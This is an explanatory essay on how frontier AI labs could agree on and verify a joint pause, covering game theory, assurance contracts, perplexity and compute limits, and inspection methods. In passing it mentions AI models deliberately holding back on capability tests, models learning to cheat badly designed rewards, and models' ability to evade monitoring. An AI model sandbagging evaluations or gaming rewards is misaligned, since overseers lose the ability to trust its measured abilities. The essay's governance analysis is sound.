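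The strongest reason to think that the labs face an assurance problem is that a disaster would harm them too. Suppose racing alone would be worth 5 to a lab if it went well, but the lab sees a 10% chance of a disaster that it would value at −15. Racing alone is then worth an average of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15 = 3, as in the original example. A lab whose leaders take catastrophic risk seriously may therefore have selfish reasons to join a pause, while one whose leaders dismiss the risk still values racing alone at 5.

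Leaders clearly differ on this, so the labs may not all rank the outcomes the same way. If one lab would race whatever the others did, and a pause fails unless every lab joins, the rest should race as well. Four labs could then truthfully say that they wanted a joint pause and still be right not to start one. Meta could be the holdout, since Zuckerberg has publicly objected to tight control of AI, but his objection does not show what Meta would do if its rivals stopped.

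Commercial pressure makes the labs' situation more like a prisoner's dilemma. A planned stock-market listing, for example, can raise the reward for continuing while others stop, and investors who do not expect a catastrophe may value that reward more than a worried chief executive does.

Labs' actions are better evidence of what they want than their statements are. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining shows that it would lose some time while rivals continued, but the delay also improved its security, and six weeks is a small part of a race. Willingness to accept inspection may reveal more, because a lab that hopes for a joint pause gains from letting inspectors in, while one that hopes to cheat has a reason to keep them out. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit embedded evaluators are therefore better evidence of an assurance problem than their praise for pacing is, provided that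 the evaluators can see enough to catch a secret training run.

The labs also partly determine which game they are in. How much a lab gains by racing while the others pause depends on how long it can stay ahead before they notice and respond. If the labs shortened that time, they could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem. A lab that cites the incentive to cheat as a reason not to pause therefore has a reason to work on detecting cheating.

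### What happens in larger groups

The calculation for four rivals implies that cooperation should be harder for groups than for pairs. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known test. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. Students in groups of 14 to 16 played a series of rounds, and in each round every student chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times his or her own number.

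Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. Everyone choosing 7 was the best outcome, and no student could gain by being the only one to choose a different number. But if even one cautious student chose 1, those who chose 7 earned only 10 cents each.

*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) reports that all seven large groups fell to the worst outcome, with the lowest number at 1 in every group after the third round. Of 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 reached the best outcome. Crawford notes that pairs whose members changed every round drifted without a clear trend, so stable partnerships seem to have mattered as well as small group size.

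Weber also collected results from several similar experiments. The table gives the share of groups at each extreme in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 (best) | Lowest choice was 1 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

A group of the four biggest American labs would fall between the groups of three and the groups of six, and success was already rare in groups of six. Adding Meta and the leading Chinese labs would take the number past six. But the comparison is limited, because the students could not speak to one another or inspect anyone's choices, and they were playing for small sums. When Blume and Ortmann let groups of nine send messages before each round, the messages helped them reach the best outcome, despite not always being unanimous.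 Weber cites other experiments in which large groups still struggled after talking.

Easy cooperation may not build trust for harder cooperation. In one part of the 1990 experiment, the researchers removed the cost of choosing a high number, so choosing 7 carried no risk. By the fifth round, 96% of the students chose it. When the cost returned, 84% dropped to the lowest number within five rounds. Labs that cooperate on low-risk measures, such as shared definitions or joint statements, may likewise learn little about how their rivals would behave in a pause that carried real risk.

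Groups did better when one cautious member could not ruin the result. In related experiments that Crawford describes, students' earnings depended on the group's middle choice instead of its lowest. These groups did not collapse, but usually settled at the middle choice from their first round. A pause that still worked with one lab holding out might be similarly robust, though how ambitious it was could depend heavily on the labs' initial choices.

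Weber found that large groups could sometimes cooperate if they grew slowly from pairs. In nine sessions, a pair played first, and newcomers who had seen the earlier results joined until there were 12 players. Three groups were still at the best outcome when they reached full size, and two more stayed at 3 or above for at least two rounds. All five groups that began with 12 players fell to the worst outcome, as did all three groups whose newcomers had not seen the earlier results.

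This gives some support to starting a pact with two labs and adding others once it has a visible record. However, the students waiting to join only watched, while labs outside a pact would keep training more capable models. Two labs might both keep to a pause and still lose their lead before a third joined.

### Promises that wait for each other

Promises of the form "I will stop once you have stopped" cannot start a pause if every lab makes them, because each lab would be waiting for the others. If all the labs had already stopped, the same promises would give them a reason to stay stopped.

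Making the promises firmer doesn't help. If each of the four biggest labs promised to stop once an inspector confirmed that the other three had stopped, none would ever have to stop. The same is true of Anthropic's June offer and Stop the AI Race's demand if the condition is that other labs have already paused, rather than agreed to pause.

A joint trigger makes each lab's pause depend on whether the others have promised to pause, rather than on whether they have already paused. Each lab might sign a statement saying, "I will stop the listed kinds of training 30 days after the last of the five named labs has signed." No lab has to stop before the others, and none has to stop unless all five sign.

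Hammond mentions a purer example from a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard, in which two computer programs play a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. Each program can be written to cooperate whenever its opponent is an exact copy. Its move depends on the rule the other will follow, so neither program has to wait for the other to act. Companies can read a signed text in a similar way, though not each other's intentions.

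In the two-lab example, a joint trigger means that neither lab can end up pausing alone because its rival refused to sign. If both labs sign, each gets 4. If only one signs, both keep racing and each gets 2, which is also what a lab gets by refusing. Signing therefore cannot leave a lab worse off than refusing, and may leave it better off, so a lab no longer needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will join.

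A trigger that needs every lab's signature also helps in the prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that refuses to sign cannot race against paused rivals. If it refuses, all the labs keep racing and each gets 2. But this works only if signing is binding. Once the pause begins, a signatory can still get 5 by cheating, so verification and enforcement remain necessary.

### How many signatures should it take?

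Requiring every named lab to sign gives each of them a veto. A pledge that takes effect after fewer signatures is harder to block but lets some labs benefit without joining. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates the choice with a town that needs a dike against a flood. If the mayor promises to start work only once enough people have volunteered, no volunteer wastes effort on a dike that is too low, but people can still stay home and hope that others volunteer. If the mayor instead requires everyone to agree, nobody can free ride, but one person's refusal stops the work and the town floods.

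Both arrangements are assurance contracts, which bind the people who accept them only if enough others accept. For labs, who signs may matter more than how many sign. A pledge triggered by any four companies could bind four careful labs while the fastest one continued. A better rule might require signatures from specific leading labs and a minimum number of others. The pledge would also need to expire if these conditions weren't met by a set date, since a lab might be reluctant to sign a promise that could take effect years later in unknown circumstances.

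Another weakness, which Tabarrok found, is that agreeing may itself be a small burden. In his example, volunteers must walk to the town hall. If they expect the plan to fail, they don't go, and it fails. For a lab, signing might annoy investors or officials even if the pause never began.

Suppose signing itself reduces a lab's payoff by 0.2 in the two-lab example. A lab should then sign if it thinks its rival is at least 10% likely to sign, far below the earlier threshold of two-thirds. But the threshold rises with the number of rivals. If there were four, each deciding independently, each would have to be about 56% likely to sign. A joint trigger thus makes the assurance problem much smaller without always eliminating it.

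### Paying labs if the agreement fails

Tabarrok proposed to remove the remaining doubt with a dominant assurance contract. The organiser promises to pay everyone who signs if too few people do. If enough people sign, they pay the agreed price and get the public good. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a contributor who pays $80 towards something worth $100 to him gains $20 if the contract succeeds and collects a bonus if it fails. He does better by signing either way, so he does not need to guess what others will do.

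In the lab example, suppose the organiser offers signers a bonus of 0.3 if the pause fails to start, while signing still costs 0.2. A lab that signs gets 3.8 if the rival also signs and 2.1 if not, while a lab that refuses gets 2 either way. Every lab that values the joint pause this highly should therefore sign, and if they all do, the organiser pays no bonus.

In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok reports that refund bonuses have since worked in his laboratory experiments with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. In those experiments people paid towards a public good, so the results support the general mechanism more than its use on companies competing for a new technology.

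The main difficulty is that the organiser must know roughly how much each participant values success. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that the contracts would seldom raise much money, because it is hard to identify many people who value a good above some minimum. Even in Tabarrok's own model, when participants' values are private and spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the organiser's most profitable contract for a large group succeeds only about half the time.

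Labs that dislike the pause could exploit the bonus. In Tabarrok's model, if participants would have to pay more for the good than it is worth to them, all but one of the people needed will sign, and they collect the bonus because the last person refuses. A sponsor who misjudged one lab's wish to pause could have to pay the others for an agreement that never took effect.

A sponsor would also need a great deal of money. Most charities might be unable to fund a bonus large enough to interest a company expecting huge profits, though governments could offer other benefits. For a smaller pact, a bonus that covers the direct costs of signing, such as legal work and preparing for inspection, might be enough. The bonus only has to outweigh what a lab loses by signing a pledge that fails. If the pledge succeeds, the lab has to believe the joint pause is worth what it gives up by pausing.

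### A pledge for researchers

Individual AI researchers could also use a joint trigger. A proposal published in May 2026 would let them promise to step away from work on advancing AI for a set number of months if enough of their peers across the frontier labs made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come in and work only on safety. The proposal left open the number of months and the number of pledges required, and suggested a survey to find out what terms researchers would accept.

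Its suggested labs were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A public website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies. Researchers could see whether the trigger was close, and the public would learn how many were willing to make a sacrifice. Part of the inspiration came from biologists who agreed to halt work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

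The pledge would reduce the fear of walking out alone, but signatories could still lose their jobs if it were triggered. Some foreign researchers in the United States would then have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor, and researchers in China might face government scrutiny. The organisers would also have to confirm that signatories really worked at the labs without exposing them to their employers, and the proposal had no complete solution to this problem.

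In a discussion of the proposed walkout, one critic estimated that less trustworthy labs were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need people at those labs to join. The critic also noted that a walkout would achieve less if progress depended mainly on computing power. The proposal's author thought the labs still needed their researchers but accepted that researchers might not be able to have a major effect for much longer. Claude already wrote most of the code merged at Anthropic, so a strike by programmers there would presumably have had more effect in 2024 than in 2026.

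The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone willing to take it on. Even a pledge that was never triggered might be informative, because signing it would show more willingness to make sacrifices than signing an open letter does. A low number of signatures would be harder to interpret. Researchers might not sign because they opposed a pause, feared dismissal or doubted that others would sign, and only the last of these is an assurance problem.

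## What would a joint pause limit, and how could each lab check the others?

A joint trigger needs an agreement, signed by the labs, that limits something an outsider can measure. "Stop frontier development" is too vague, since two honest labs could disagree about whether a week's work had broken the rule. Researchers and labs have proposed limits on the size of training runs, on the computing power a lab spends on AI research, on the use of new models to build their successors, and on models' measured capabilities. The quantities easiest to check, such as the number of chips, tend to be only loosely related to danger.

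### Limiting the size of training runs

Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). For most language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

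*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a proposal on the Alignment Forum, would let the largest permitted run grow by a fixed proportion each year. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. In year *Y* the limit would be

log₁₀(FLOP) = 24 + 0.2 × (*Y* − 2022)

The limit rises by about 58% a year and reaches 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026, just enough for the model in the example. The proposal counts from 2022 instead of from the day of the negotiations so that nobody can get a looser limit by delaying the talks while models grow.

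A cap on the size of training runs would slow labs that improve their models by making them bigger, but it would do little about a lab that learned to get the same model from half the computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. A lab could also split one run into several that each stayed under the cap, or use an old, large model to write training data for a new one. The rules could treat related runs as one, but somebody would have to decide which runs were related.

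### Limiting computing power for research

A pact could instead limit how much computing power each lab spends on research, leaving the rest for serving customers or safety work. Labs find more efficient methods by running many experiments, so this limit would slow the efficiency gains that a cap on size does not restrict.

It would also be easier to evade by relabelling. An experiment that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable, and AI agents use chips in much the same way whether they are doing research or working for customers. Inspectors would need to know both how many chips there were and what they were doing.

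A lab that had moved 30,000 chips from research to customers could move them back within days. That would reassure labs that fear being unable to resume research quickly if the pact collapsed, but it would also let capabilities jump once the restriction ended. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls this stored-up progress an overhang and notes that nearly every proposal for slowing AI creates one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would also limit the discovery of better training methods, so that labs did not accumulate improvements they were not yet allowed to use. That limit would be harder to check than one on chips, because a new method may take only a few lines of code and a researcher can remember it after changing jobs.

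### Making labs wait before using a new model

A waiting period, such as Anthropic's 14 days, limits what a lab does with a model after training it. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement and give people time to examine the model first.

A fixed waiting period before a lab can use each new model for research matters more as new models arrive faster. With a 14-day wait, a lab that finishes a model every 90 days can use its newest model on 76 of those days, while one that finishes a model every 28 days can do so only half the time. But the lab can keep using its previous model during the wait, and it could label a nearly finished model "unfinished" and use it before the waiting period begins. Chip counts would not reveal either practice, so an inspector would need the lab's internal records of which models it used for which tasks.

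### Limiting a capability score

A limit on what models can do targets the danger most directly. Labs might agree, for instance, not to build a model that scores above a certain level on tests of hacking or AI research. However, a lab that wanted a low score could test its model without the tools or extra training that would bring out its full ability. The model might also hold back on purpose. And because a lab learns the score only after training, it would discover that a model exceeded the limit only once the model existed.

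Perplexity, the text-prediction score that OpenAI favours, avoids some of these problems, and labs can forecast it fairly well before a large run begins. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the passage has *N* tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

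and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Researchers also call log-perplexity the loss. Lower scores are better on both measures.

Suppose two models read a line of computer code, "return total / count", as four tokens.

| Token | Model A's probability | −ln *p* | Model B's probability | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| total | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
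| / | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| count | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| **Average (log-perplexity)** | | **0.80** | | **0.69** |

Model A's perplexity is about 2.24 and Model B's is about 1.99. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using this measure to set limits for the whole industry (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). His September essay, *An Alien Mind*, was a more general warning. Labs would adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. As an example of the tools Pachocki has in mind, Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide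 limits on AI models*, gives a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

He did publish OpenAI's own scores, although he acknowledged they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures. The table also converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability a model gave the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

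| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% |

Some news reports call the published figures perplexity, but they must be logarithms, because perplexity can never be below 1.

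Small changes in the score have accompanied large changes in ability, so the exact position of a limit would matter a great deal. The scores are also changing faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years at the old rate and would take less than five months at the new one. The sudden acceleration may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact and that OpenAI admits its test set is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.

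### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The two companies' scores cannot be compared. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that each lab measures its models on its own private code. One company's code may be more predictable than the other's. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 80 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 80, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second looks worse because its average loss is higher.

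These difficulties look solvable. An outside body could hold a shared test set and report the loss per character instead of per token. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could build such a test set fairly easily. The labs would still have to agree on the third party, and Pachocki's essay does not name anyone to judge compliance.

Kaplan's more fundamental objection is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a lab trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. Anthropic scored several OpenAI models on its internal index of overall capability. The capability scores in the table come from *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, and the loss figures come from *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), a column by 极客慢生活.

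| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, the loss hardly changed across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, while the capability score rose from 130 to 140.

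Kaplan also warned that a lab could easily make its loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example, a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. Any Z in the test text would have a probability of zero, making the model's perplexity infinite. A milder trick would be to make a model give a tenth of its probability to nonsense. This would cut the probability of each correct token by 10% and raise the log-perplexity by −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. A model with a true score of 0.69 would appear to score 0.80, and the lab could remove the nonsense later. Auditors would probably notice either trick, but a lab might also change its training for an innocent reason and worsen the score.

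His last objection is that labs facing a cap on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns by earning rewards may learn to cheat if the reward is badly designed. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. That is a good reason to worry about reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that a cap would make matters worse. If labs already do as much reinforcement learning as they usefully can, a cap would not shift much effort to it.

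Kaplan's examples also come mainly from a period when OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar pretraining scores, but that the scores began improving again with GPT-5.3. A cap would therefore restrain more progress now than it would have in 2024. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would remain under a cap, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (likely range 35% to 75%). If this also held for the leading labs, a cap could at most roughly halve their speed. Ivanov is unsure that it would, partly because labs under a cap would have more reason to improve their models in other ways.

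The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed "perplexity and other measurements" and acknowledged, among other limitations, that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues would accept even a simple perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would create a standard that labs could improve. A combined limit seems better than perplexity alone, but each added measure would give the labs more to negotiate and require inspectors to see more of their work.

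### What evaluators inside a lab can see

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI. One consists of security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The paper concludes that these layers could eventually let states verify compliance, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

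The layers are useful together because they can fail for different reasons. If a cheat had a 50% chance of evading each of six independent layers, it would evade all of them less than 2% of the time. But hiding a data centre would defeat every method that depends on equipment at a known site. If only the three human layers remained, the chance of evading them all would rise to 12.5%.

Labs can also check each other through embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to admit. An evaluator can read training records and code, question staff and see which models the researchers are using. This access makes evaluators the best check on a waiting period, and probably on a perplexity limit too. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could inspect the training data and algorithms for tricks, then give a model some extra training to bring out any hidden ability.

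Evaluators can miss work that a lab keeps off the systems they are allowed to see, such as a run in a partner's data centre. A small team also cannot read everything that thousands of staff and AI agents produce. Such access also exposes almost all of a lab's secrets, including training methods that its rivals would want. This risk is manageable if the evaluators tell the other labs only whether the limits have been kept. But those labs must trust the evaluators' judgement without seeing the evidence, so they would probably want a say in choosing the evaluators.

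### Checking records of computing use

An inspector can use records of computing use to check whether a lab has explained what all its chips were doing. The inspector multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time, then compares the result with the jobs the lab has declared. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 100,000 of them could perform about 10²⁶ in 30 days. If the declared jobs accounted for only 70% of that, the other 30% would be enough for several training runs of the size that the cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year permits in 2026.

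The lab might have an innocent explanation, since chips break down and sit idle. It might also have given false descriptions of its jobs. To test the descriptions, an inspector could pick parts of a training run at random, rerun them from saved copies of the model and check that the results match. If 5% of the parts were false, checking 60 of them would catch at least one about 95% of the time. These checks would not find a run that the lab had left out of its records.

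Labs and cloud companies already keep detailed records for billing and scheduling, so a basic version of this check could start soon. Rerunning parts of the work is harder, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. It also requires the lab's data, code and model weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. A secure facility could protect these secrets by doing the rerun and reporting only whether the results matched.

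### Locating and securing chips

An inspector can estimate a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond must have come from no more than 150 kilometres away. Real networks are slower, so the estimate is less precise, but it is usually good enough to tell whether a chip has left the country.

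Location checks would help detect smuggling, and they reveal little beyond where a company keeps its chips. Some recent chips already contain the secure keys needed for these checks, so checking them would mostly require software and a network of trusted servers. The checks can't show what a chip is computing, and they don't work on older chips that lack a secure key.

More advanced security features could let a chip produce a signed certificate of the work it had done. In principle, this could prove that a training run had stayed under a limit without revealing the model. But the certificates would be only as trustworthy as the chip. Someone with physical possession of the chip might find a way to tamper with it, and its owner might fear that the manufacturer had added a hidden way to spy or to switch it off. New features would also take years to design, test and install in enough chips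 to matter.

Monitoring devices outside the chips avoid some of this distrust, because both parties can help build them. A network tap records the data passing between chips. Large-scale training requires many chips to exchange data constantly, so its traffic usually looks different from the traffic of a model answering customers. Power sensors can show whether supposedly idle chips are working hard. The sensors reveal relatively little confidential information, but a tap could expose a company's data and model weights, so the tap would need to keep its recordings sealed and release only small samples for checking.

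Either device could in principle be added to existing data centres, so this approach is faster than replacing the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is fairly optimistic that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology. But they would have to do a lot of engineering and testing first.

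### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count its chips, check serial numbers and seal equipment that is supposed to stay off. Satellites can help them find sites to visit. With cooling and supporting equipment, 100,000 H100s need roughly 140 megawatts, and the power connections and cooling systems for a site of that size are hard to hide.

A site with 10,000 chips needs only about a tenth as much power and could be mistaken for an ordinary industrial building. Counting the chips at a known site does not show what they are computing. A visit may reveal a company's layout, suppliers and total capacity, but it need not reveal how the company trains its models if the inspectors have no access to the computers. Satellite monitoring and site visits need no new technology, so the main requirement is permission to enter.

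### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

People who work at a lab may know about violations that no instrument would find, including plans to cheat that no one has carried out yet. The chance that someone will report a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of 200 people had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. As AI takes over more research, a hidden project will need fewer staff, so whistleblowing may become less reliable as the danger grows.

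Whistleblower programmes can begin now. Since January 2026, for example, California's SB 53 has protected certain employees of frontier AI companies who report serious dangers. A joint pause could go further by giving staff at every lab a confidential channel to the same outside body. Reports may expose trade secrets or turn out to be mistaken, so the body would need to investigate them before telling the other labs. It could also interview staff regularly instead of waiting for someone to come forward.

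Intelligence agencies can already intercept messages, recruit informants and track purchases of chips and power equipment. They are the main way to find facilities that a government has hidden. But their findings are hard to use in a pact, because proving an accusation may reveal how the agency learned of the violation. An agency could also steal a company's technology while looking for violations. Labs cannot legally spy on one another this way, so they would depend on governments, which might not share what they found.

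### A draft treaty

The most detailed plan for combining these methods is a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. To keep developers from evading the limit by improving existing models, the treaty would also ban post-training (the stages after pretraining, including reinforcement learning) above 10²³ FLOP. People could keep using current models.

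These limits are strict. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, roughly 20 times as much as the treaty would allow.

Countries would also have to register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At the speed given above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so someone who stayed below the registration threshold could not quickly complete a banned run. But a cheat could combine many small groups, so the treaty would also require tracking where chips go after they leave the factory.

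The treaty would also prohibit some research, including work that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Any fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as better methods let people do more with less, and the research ban addresses this weakness. The ban would also be the hardest part of the treaty to verify, since researchers can develop ideas with little equipment. According to the paper, the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but new training methods could weaken it and the political will does not yet exist. The plan is far more restrictive than anything the labs have offered to accept.

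### How much proof would be enough?

How much proof a lab needs depends on how much a rival could gain before being caught. A rival secretly using 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and one of 10²⁵ in about a month. Inspections every three months would find the chips too late to prevent either run, but might still be frequent enough if one extra run gave the rival only a small lead.

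The four biggest American labs could probably begin a limited pause with existing methods. They operate under the same federal law and rely on cloud companies, lenders and suppliers that keep records. Their staff often move between companies and can speak to the press. A secret project would therefore leave evidence in many places, and a court could order a company to hand it over. Embedded evaluators, computing records and a shared whistleblower channel might miss some small violations but would have a good chance of finding a large training run within weeks. As the two-lab example showed, detection that fast can greatly reduce how confident a lab must be before it joins.

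A pause between the United States and China would need stronger proof, because a government could help its companies to cheat.

| Method | Among American labs | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Possible now, if labs trust the same evaluators | Each state might suspect the other's evaluators of spying |
| Computing records | Useful, because outside companies hold matching records | A state could order its companies to falsify them |
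| Chip location and security | Less important while labs use known data centres | Important, but neither side may trust chips the other made or controls |
| Data-centre inspections | Possible now by agreement | Possible in principle, but hidden or military sites are a serious problem |
| Whistleblowers | Stronger legal protection and a free press | Much riskier for people in China |
| Intelligence gathering | Unsuitable for labs to use on one another | Necessary for finding secret sites |

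Arms-control experts have developed ways for governments that distrust each other to share equipment. Each side can supply several identical devices, for example, and let the other choose at random which to install and which to take apart to look for hidden features. The same approach could work for network taps and power sensors, but engineers would first have to build devices that survive deliberate attack.

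A pause limited to American labs could last only as long as their lead over China. That may be too little time to develop the devices a wider agreement would need, so work on them would have to start well before the American pause.

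## What have the labs done to build a joint pause?

By early December 2026, the leading American labs had made many statements about slowing down together, published some research on how to do it, and begun running a few of the checks that a joint pause would need. No two of them had announced written terms for a pause.

A speech takes an afternoon and an inspection system takes months, so it makes sense to sort the labs' efforts into four levels.

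1. Public statements are what a lab or its leaders say they want or would do.
2. Research is published work on how a joint pause could function, such as what it should limit or how labs could verify it.
3. Installed parts are things a joint pause would need that a lab already runs in its own operations, whatever its rivals do.
4. Agreed terms are a text that two or more labs have accepted, which specifies what must stop and lets each lab check on the others.

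A lab can do a lot for safety without helping to build a joint pause. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release is general safety work, because it would be just as useful if no rival ever paused. Work on a joint pause helps labs stop together or check on one another. Embedded evaluators do both kinds of work, since they can look for dangers in one lab's models and could also confirm to other labs that it had stopped.

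### Early research inside the labs

OpenAI's researchers were working on cooperation between labs well before any lab offered to pause. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked for or advised OpenAI at the time, argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. They identified five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust that others will cooperate, a larger gain if everyone cooperates, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperative rival, and a worse outcome if nobody cooperates.

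These factors fit the earlier two-lab example. Trust is the probability that the rival will pause, and the other four are the payoffs. Changing any one payoff by a point in favour of cooperation lowers the confidence a lab needs in its rival from two-thirds to one-half. If all four change by a point, pausing is at least as good as racing whatever the rival does. The paper recommended that labs correct false beliefs about an AI race, collaborate on shared research problems, open their work to more oversight, and reward high safety standards.

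*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by 58 co-authors from 30 organisations, proposed ten ways for outsiders to check what AI developers say about their systems. Several now appear in plans for a pause, including third-party audits, shared incident reports, secure chips and precise measurement of computing power. The report recommended that at least one lab measure in great detail the computing power used in a single project and publish the lessons.

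Two co-authors of the 2020 report went on to work on the same problem elsewhere. Elizabeth Barnes founded METR, which now has staff inside Anthropic, and Jack Clark helped to found Anthropic and co-wrote its June 2026 essay. But no lab drew on either paper to publish draft terms for a joint pause. When Anthropic called in June for a verifiable pause, The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* observed that labs still had no way to confirm that rivals had stopped, no agreed thresholds, and no body with the authority to call a pause.

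Lab researchers also contributed to later work on government-led controls. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues, considered an international organisation that would set safety standards and monitor whether countries followed them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues, several of them from OpenAI, explained that governments could use chips to monitor and restrict AI development because large numbers of chips are detectable, officials can count them, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Both papers would help someone designing a joint pause, but they addressed governments more than rival companies.

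### The Frontier Model Forum

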